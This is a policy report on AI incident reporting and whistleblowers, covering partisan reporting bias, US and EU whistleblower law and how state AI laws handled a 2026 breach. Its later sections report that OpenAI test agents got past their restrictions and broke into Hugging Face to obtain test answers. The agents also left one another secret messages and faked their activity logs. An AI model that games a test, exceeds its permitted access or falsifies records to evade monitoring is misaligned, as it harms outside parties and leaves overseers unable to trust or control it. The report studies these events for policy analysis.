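In May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccinations in about four months, roughly 30 a day. His figure came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and counted reports of deaths that followed a vaccination, not deaths that a vaccine had caused. The FDA required vaccine providers to report such deaths whatever the apparent cause. CIDRAP's *States that lean Republican report more COVID vaccine-related adverse events, study finds* notes the CDC's warning that the reports alone cannot show whether a vaccine caused an illness.

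Some deaths would follow even a harmless vaccine. Suppose a million elderly people, of whom 2% normally die each year, all get vaccinated on the same day. About 380 of them will die within a week anyway. If doctors report all of those deaths, a critic can truthfully announce 380 deaths after vaccination. Like a count of aviation reports, that figure means little without a denominator, which here is the number of people vaccinated. Researchers also need to know how many of those people would have died anyway. A total of 600 deaths in that week would be alarming among one million such people, where about 380 are expected, but not among two million, where about 770 are expected.

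Ignoring the database would be just as wrong. In April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot, out of more than 6.8 million doses. The cases stood out because the patients had both clots and low platelet counts, an unusual combination. A few detailed reports of an unusual condition can be better evidence than thousands of reports of common illnesses.

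The rates that Asch and colleagues studied were already divided by the number of people vaccinated, so that adjustment does not remove the effect of attitudes. Active surveillance deals with the problem more directly. Researchers define a group of people in advance and search their medical records for particular diagnoses, whether or not anybody blamed the vaccine. The CDC does this with records from several large healthcare organisations. The US armed forces have records on all their members, and the Military Health System's *Report on Health Conditions* (2026) gives rates of various conditions after vaccination and after COVID-19 infection per 100,000 person-years (equivalent to following 100,000 people for a year). Worried patients may still see a doctor sooner about mild symptoms, but a heart attack will usually appear in the records whatever the patient's politics.

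### Public reports about AI

AI laws that accept reports from the public, as California's does, are likely to face the same problem. Suppose two developers' models each cause 1,000 similar failures in a month. Normally 2% of users who experience a failure report it, but a political campaign against one of the companies raises that share to 3% among its users. The authority receives 20 reports about one company and 30 about the other. The second company's model looks 50% more dangerous, and adjusting for the number of users doesn't change this if both models have the same number.

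As in the flu vaccine comparison, the authority could check reports of a fault that nobody has politicised, such as the model going offline. If the second company also receives 50% more of those reports, its users probably complain more in general. If it doesn't, either politics or a real difference in safety could explain the gap, and Prasad's objection applies again. To find out which, an auditor would have to count the failures in a random sample of each company's logs, including those that no user reported.

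Combining public reports with developers' own reports would make the total even harder to interpret, because over-reporting by a company's critics could offset under-reporting by the company and happen to produce a plausible total. If an authority published the two kinds of report separately and marked which ones had been checked, readers could at least see where each number came from.

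## Whistleblower channels

Users can report only the AI failures that reach them, while employees also see failed tests, near misses and warnings that managers overruled. A whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, may therefore be the only person who can reveal an incident that a company wants to hide. In the reporting model, whistleblowers raise the chance that an incident is discovered.

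Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden incident, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If a new law makes all 20 feel safer and raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. If the law protects only four of them, it rises to only 41%. These figures are hypothetical, and in practice colleagues influence each other, but a law that covers few people can leave the chance that nobody reports almost as high as before.

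### Four routes for a complaint

The table compares the routes open to an employee of a US AI company.

| Route | Who receives the complaint | Main protection | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | A manager, company lawyer or anonymous hotline | State law, if the complaint fits its terms | The managers whose decisions are at issue |
| Regulator | A state attorney general, financial regulator or AI authority | State law, plus federal securities law for financial misconduct | Officials who decide not to investigate |
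| Legislature | A member or committee | Federal securities law for financial misconduct, but little specific to AI | The majority party, which controls most subpoenas and hearings |
| Press | A journalist | Mostly the journalist's promise of confidentiality | Editors, or an employer that enforces a confidentiality agreement |

An internal complaint keeps trade secrets inside the company and reaches the people who can fix the fault fastest, but those people may also have caused it. A regulator can demand documents, which a journalist usually can't do. A legislator from the minority party can receive a complaint but may be unable to force anyone to answer it.

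A whistleblower's choice of channel can look political. An engineer who distrusts a Republican administration might go to a Democratic state attorney general, and Republicans might treat the complaint as a partisan attack.

US law protects AI whistleblowers unevenly. General state laws may cover someone who reports fraud or another crime, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of publicly traded companies who report securities violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law the company has broken may have no protection.

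### The 2019 complaint about the president's call with Ukraine

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, then a leading candidate for the Democratic nomination, and Biden's son Hunter. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that Trump was using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. The officer had not heard the call and relied largely on other officials' accounts of it.

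A 1998 law sets out how such a complaint reaches Congress:

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

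Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general and a Trump appointee, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire did not pass it on within seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because it was about the president's diplomacy and not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so Maguire had no duty to send it to Congress.

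Atkinson disagreed. On 9 September he told the committees that the complaint existed, but not what it alleged. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House committee, then subpoenaed the complaint. Congress received it on 25 September, the day the White House published a memorandum of the call. Nearly 70 inspectors general later urged the Justice Department to withdraw or change its opinion, warning that it could deter other whistleblowers.

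Trump called the conversation "perfect" and the complaint a political hack job. Maguire testified that he had followed legal advice in an unprecedented situation and that the whistleblower had acted in good faith. Republicans objected that the whistleblower had little first-hand knowledge and had contacted Schiff's staff before filing, although Schiff had said his committee had not spoken directly with the whistleblower. Schiff's spokesman replied the staff had only advised the whistleblower to hire a lawyer and go to an inspector general.

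Trump and some of his supporters also tried to expose the officer. Trump demanded to meet his accuser and said whoever had supplied the information was "close to a spy". The officer's lawyers said people had offered a $50,000 reward for the officer's identity. In October, a conservative-leaning website published a name, which the lawyers would neither confirm nor deny. Senator Rand Paul urged journalists to print it. During Trump's impeachment trial, Paul submitted a question containing a name, and Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read the question aloud.

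Those who wanted the officer named argued that an accused person deserves to confront an accuser and that the officer's motives mattered. The officer's lawyers offered written answers under oath and said other evidence had superseded the complaint. The law generally barred Atkinson from revealing the officer's identity without consent, but it did not clearly bar a president or a senator from doing so.

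Officials with first-hand knowledge later testified about the pressure on Ukraine. The House impeached Trump in December 2019 and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In April Trump fired Atkinson, complaining that he had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson, like Chris Krebs at CISA, had only assessed other people's information, and he believed he had lost his job for following the law.

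The complaint reached Congress largely because Atkinson told the committees that it existed. Otherwise, an official who answered to the president could have withheld a complaint about the president, and Congress would not have known to ask for it. A recipient of AI complaints could have a similar duty to tell an outside body how many it has received and whether anyone has held one back.

### The independence of the Special Counsel

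The Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures from federal employees, including those who handle AI incident reports, and investigates retaliation against them. Engineers at AI companies can't use it. If a CISA employee saw a colleague leak a developer's report to damage the company, the office would be one of the few places outside the agency to complain. Its independence affects whether a limit on how the government uses AI incident reports would work in practice.

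The 1978 law that created the Office of Special Counsel lets the president remove the Special Counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, who held the post, without citing any of these causes. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal (Democracy Docket, *Federal Watchdog Head Drops Lawsuit Challenging His Dismissal*). The administration argued that the limit on removal was unconstitutional because it kept the president from installing his preferred agency head (LAist).

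On 5 March an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case continued, and Dellinger dropped his case the next day. He called his odds at the Supreme Court "long", according to Howe. The appeals judges later explained that the office is hard to distinguish from two financial agencies because a single person runs it (Libertarian Guide's *D.C. Circuit Issues Opinion Explaining Stay*). The Supreme Court had already let presidents remove the heads of both agencies. Dellinger warned that a Special Counsel who was not independent could do "immediate, grievous, and, I fear, uncorrectable" harm (Roll Call (2025)).

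The Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026, ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from firing at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*). The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and HR Dive notes that Chief Justice Roberts avoided applying the ruling to other officials. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling puts the Merit Systems Protection Board's independence in doubt. The board decides the retaliation cases that the Special Counsel brings, so the president may now be able to fire both the official who investigates those cases and the board members who decide them.

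The Senate still has some influence. Trump's first nominee to replace Dellinger, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew in October 2025 after several Republican senators said they would oppose him (Axios' *Trump nominee Ingrassia bows out amid GOP pushback* (2025)). In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis, who had run the office day to day since April 2025 (U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026)). Baldis previously worked for Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long championed whistleblowers.

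Baldis told senators that the U.S. Office of Special Counsel is a "secure, confidential, independent channel" and pledged to enforce the law "without regard to partisan considerations" (*Testimony of Charles N. Baldis*, 2026). Federal employees made 2,535 disclosures to the office in fiscal 2025, a record and 44% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. The increase may reflect trust in the office or how much employees had to complain about in a year of mass dismissals.

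The office sent 23 disclosures to agency heads for investigation, down from 28, and the share of new disclosures it sent fell from 1.6% to 0.9%. The office may have become more reluctant to confront agencies, but an influx of weaker complaints would also lower the share. Dellinger also led the office for the first four months of that year.

The office's treatment of dismissed probationary workers, most of them recent hires, is easier to interpret. Under Dellinger, the office asked the board to suspend some of the dismissals, and the board temporarily reinstated thousands of people. After his removal, the office filed a brief against a group of dismissed workers, arguing that agencies may dismiss probationary staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Lawyers can hold either view in good faith, but federal workers saw the office switch sides after the president replaced its head.

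Baldis gave the Senate examples of successful disclosures about mines, prisons, veterans' refunds and pilots' medical certificates. He also cited a case in which the Education Department confirmed that its "former leadership" had deliberately violated a court order. None of his examples involved allegations against the current White House, which would be a harder test of the office's independence.

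### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, the stake he had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, but the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

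In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks they feared.

The following month, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Grassley's office gave the letter to AP. Five senators also wrote to Altman. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the commission acted. AIWI also dates OpenAI's policy against retaliation to April 2024, a month before the press revealed the exit terms, so a written policy was evidently not enough to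 make departing staff feel free to speak.

Journalists achieved in days what the regulator has not visibly done in two years. They could do so because Kokotajlo was willing to risk the money, which most employees may not be willing to do.

### Protections in California, Congress and the EU

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, prohibits developers from retaliating against "covered employees" or using contracts to silence them. The law defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes an engineer who happens to overhear something or a contractor who runs a test. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

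Under SB 53, covered employees may take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. Employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

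Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must send monthly updates to the person who complained and, at least once a quarter, tell directors and officers about the complaints, except any officer accused of wrongdoing in them. A manager can therefore no longer lawfully hide a complaint from the directors. But the directors may have the same interests as the manager, and in a small safety team the details of a complaint could reveal who made it.

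The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. The bill would also cover reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, but could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The right to sue matters if employees distrust the administration, because officials who ignored a complaint could delay the case but not end it.

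The bill's sponsors include both Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, and Democrats, such as Brian Schatz (U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), and 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the committee responsible (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the bill was referred to that committee on the day it was introduced.

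In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Even campaigners for AI regulation have had other priorities. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" but left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands.

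The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. The EU's legal protection against retaliation was not due to cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026, so early users had to rely on anonymity. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

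### AI complaints in 2025 and 2026

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, recounts the exchange from messages the *Times* had seen. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to a summary of the *Times* story.

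Those warnings reached the right people but did not change anything. The story does not show that better monitoring would have prevented the breach. But Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employees if they had gone to the government beforehand, because the danger was not obviously illegal. SB 53 might not have helped much either, since a break-in at one company could cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

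Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings about its chatbot, Grok, to company leaders. He sued in June 2026, alleging that he had repeatedly warned them about weak safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), he now heads a think tank on AI safety and filed the suit three days before the planned stock market listing of SpaceX, xAI's parent. The timing gave him leverage but has no bearing on whether his claims are true.

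Kim's case may depend on what California's general whistleblower law covers. The employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw says in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* that the law covers threats to public safety as well as suspected lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues, however, read most state laws as protecting only reports of legal violations, with New York's an exception.

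Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the firing had no connection with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees who see such a case learn to keep quiet, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

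Some insiders have resigned and gone straight to the public. Jacob Coxon did so in September, and David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, followed in October with an essay in *The Atlantic* (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)). Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". Resigning avoids the risk of dismissal and attracts attention, but the person loses access to later evidence.

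Outsiders can complain too, though they have less information than employees. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model without following its own safety plan. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The group had to rely on published documents, whereas an employee might have known what the company had tested.

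### Judging whistleblowers by whom they hurt

Public opinion of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, suggests that people judge disclosures partly by which side they damage. In June 2013, when Barack Obama was president and WikiLeaks was helping Edward Snowden, a YouGov poll found that its net rating (the percentage who liked it minus the percentage who disliked it) was −47 among Republicans and −3 among Democrats. By December 2016, after WikiLeaks had published Democrats' hacked emails, its net rating had risen to +27 among Republicans and fallen to −28 among Democrats.

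The polls compare different leaks at different times, so partisanship may not explain the whole change. WikiLeaks is also a publisher, and some people who like a whistleblower may dislike the site that publishes the documents. A cleaner test would give two randomly assigned groups the same account of an AI incident and vary only which party the disclosure embarrassed.

In *Can Citizens Discern?* (2017), Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro and Matthew Winters reported an experiment in Brazil that used a similar method. They described a hypothetical mayor and randomly varied whether a corruption allegation came from federal auditors or the opposition party. People judged the mayor more harshly when it came from the auditors. They sensibly took the accuser's interests into account and were still willing to believe a source with less to gain.

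AI warnings already meet partisan suspicion. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump dismissed them as a "hoax" and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for growing concern about AI risk. He signed a safety accord with the leading companies the same month. That autumn, an engineer who complained about AI risks could expect some of the president's supporters to see the complaint as a Democratic talking point, whatever the engineer's politics.

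### When the insider is partisan

Whistleblowers can be partisan, and an employee who hates the government's AI policy has a motive to exaggerate an incident at a company that works with the government. In 2019, Michael Atkinson, the US intelligence community's inspector general, reviewed a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump. He found some signs that the whistleblower had an "arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate, but still judged the complaint credible because other information supported it. Bias is a reason to check a complaint more carefully, but it may also explain why one insider spoke when colleagues with the same facts did not.

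Whistleblower complaints about AI are often easier to check than accounts of a private conversation. If an engineer alleges that a model entered an outside company's network, the developer's and victim's logs can confirm or refute it. If the claim is that executives ignored warnings, investigators can check their emails. Predictions that a future model will be dangerous are much harder to verify, so the insider's motives and record matter more.

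A second witness makes an allegation more credible only if that person has separate evidence. Suppose a biased employee would make a false allegation 30% of the time. Two such employees who reached their conclusions independently would both make one only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both heard the same rumour, or belong to the same political group at work, the figure could stay close to 30%.

Several channels make it harder for one party to suppress a complaint, but they also let a partisan insider pick the friendliest recipient. An engineer can reduce suspicion of partisanship by sending the same evidence to a Democratic attorney general and a Republican senator. Each then has a reason to check whether the other is exaggerating or ignoring the complaint.

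## State AI laws and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unlike an engineer with a complaint, a developer can't choose who receives the required report. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

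### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

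A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer can fit all this into a paragraph, but may still be uncomfortable explaining why its own incident meets a definition that mentions deception and catastrophe.

A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report, according to Monitor Daily's *Who’s Monitoring the Monster*. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. Only the attorney general, an elected official, can sue to collect it. In the reporting model's worked example, a $1 million penalty for concealment is enough to make reporting the better choice only if the company thinks the chance of its report being used politically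 is below 5.5%.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the law. Governor Kathy Hochul said the law was based on California's, and CalMatters reported that New York planned to rewrite most of it to match California's wording. The deadlines still differ, but a company that has to report in both states will have to be ready within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline matters less.

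Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent firm (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). The law firm Akerman observes that this requirement draws on private auditors' expertise because the state may lack its own.

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but the attorney general or the emergency office may send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A report that a developer files with California because it distrusts the White House could therefore still reach the White House. The reporting section lacks the federal cyber-incident law's limit on how reports may be used, and nothing in it stops a plaintiff from demanding a report in a lawsuit.

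### The four categories of critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
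2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) comes to pass and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

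The first three require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The harm requirement was partly a political compromise. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that California lawmakers weakened the duty to report hacking incidents before passing the bill.

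The laws also apply only to developers of frontier models. California encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider that gap urgent because University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers would not necessarily see such an attack, so requiring only them to report incidents could miss it.

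### Applying the definition to the breach

OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements, and an incident must meet all three.

**Deception.** The agents got around restrictions OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may have been using every means available to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

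A later investigation strengthened the case for deception. In late August, according to Mission Local, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Persistence alone is a poor explanation for falsified logs, but OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to fool whatever scored the test, not the people monitoring them.

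KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The law's wording favours their reading, since it exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A company might reply that anyone who tests a model's hacking skill should expect it to attack the controls around it.

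**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this element is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage, and this breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophe includes cyberattacks that no human supervises and models that evade their developer's control. Hugging Face suffered that kind of event on a much smaller scale.

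"Materially" has no numerical threshold. Suppose the breach persuades an official that the chance of a billion-dollar AI attack in the coming year is two in 1,000 rather than one in 1,000. The official could truthfully say that the risk has doubled or that it has risen by a tenth of a percentage point, and could use either description to support a decision.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about the logs. The office was still defending its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying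 with the law.

OpenAI had given a public account of the breach, though the law did not require one, and had told the EU's AI Office about it, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. But California could not require a report or choose its form.

### Vague triggers and narrow ones

The breach exposed two opposite weaknesses in the definition. Three of the categories are clear, but they require injury or mass damage, so they clearly did not cover the breach. The category about deception might have covered it, but only if the company and the state both read several disputed words in a particular way.

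Small differences in how officials interpret the law have a large effect when an incident must satisfy several elements to be reportable. Suppose an even-handed official has a 60% chance of finding each of the three elements met, independently of the others. That official will call the incident reportable 22% of the time (0.6³). An official who leans towards the company, with a 40% chance on each element, will call it reportable 6% of the time, and one who leans against the company, with an 80% chance, 51% of the time. None of these officials needs to take an unreasonable view of any single element.

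The company has a similar choice, and if it expects officials to be hostile, it has reason to fear both options. Filing gives the state a written argument that the company's model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. If the company doesn't file and the attorney general disagrees with its reading, it will look as though it concealed the incident.

Observers can then find a political motive in whatever the official decides. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The emergency office is part of his administration, so a critic could suspect that it preferred not to find fault with OpenAI or with the governor's record, though there is no evidence that it did. Arnold and Llerena, who favored broader reporting, had already concluded that the law arguably did not apply.

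Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 too covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53.

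A narrower trigger would reduce such suspicions. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer without the owner's permission. Hugging Face could have confirmed that from its own records, and the politics of the official in charge would hardly matter. But this rule would miss an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Lawmakers who list specific events also tend to list those that have already happened, and so miss new kinds.

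Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on how much the government and the public are likely to learn from a report, and let an agency refine it through rules. That would work better for new kinds of incidents. It would also give officials more discretion than the current wording does, so their opponents would have more decisions to question.

### Investigations without a report

Other officials from both parties pursued OpenAI without waiting for an incident report. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa Republican Brenna Bird, told the company to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. He then served a subpoena the day after news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own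 inquiry, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

State officials did not always describe the breach accurately. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the agents had been running in an internal test. A short mandatory report would have given every office the same basic facts.

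California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A court has yet to decide these allegations. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

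OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta put the figure in the introduction to his public complaint against the company. This looks like accountability rather than political use, since the figure bears directly on whether OpenAI was careless. Other developers will still notice that OpenAI's frank answer to a regulator was used against it in a lawsuit, and that Bonta sued partly because he thought the company had held back too much.

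The figure also matters for California's first summary of critical safety incidents. The emergency office must submit the summary to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must aggregate and anonymise the information. If it treats most losses of control as it treated the Hugging Face breach, the summary could include few incidents or none. If the count is zero, readers could not tell whether the companies had no serious incidents, had incidents below the threshold or had failed to report. Newsom leaves office within days of the deadline, so his successor will have to explain the number.

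#### Keeping evidence and sorting reports

LaRoche criticizes the state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could send California its one-paragraph account and let the detailed logs expire on their usual schedule. General rules of litigation require a company to preserve relevant material once it expects a lawsuit, and the letter from the 15 attorneys general made it hard to deny that one was expected. But a near miss would not prompt such a letter if nobody outside the company knew about it.

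Evidence is particularly valuable when people distrust the official who made the decision. Snow's conclusion depended partly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and the logs that METR and Redwood examined are the best evidence of that. If a company keeps its logs, an official from another party can check the decision later. Outside investigations may still be incomplete. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

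The date of discovery, too, can be established only from records. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring has more time. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to watch or restrain the models they test.

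A lower threshold would bring in more reports than an emergency office could investigate closely. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year, the office would receive 400 reports, or more than one a day. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, advises California to treat the triage of incident information as an early design choice that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Triage means deciding which reports need action now and which can wait. Arnold and Llerena suggest making it easier by asking for a simple notice at first and a fuller account after the developer has dealt with the emergency.

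Sorting reports gives officials another chance to favour or harass a company, since an office can hurt an opponent just by investigating its reports first. Outsiders could check for this if the office published its order of priority, with continuing harm at the top. They might also ask who advises the office. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works there, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to do this work, so a suspicious reader will find such ties around almost any expert body.

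### The federal campaign against state laws

Federal officials were trying to displace state AI laws before SB 53 took effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing such laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding.

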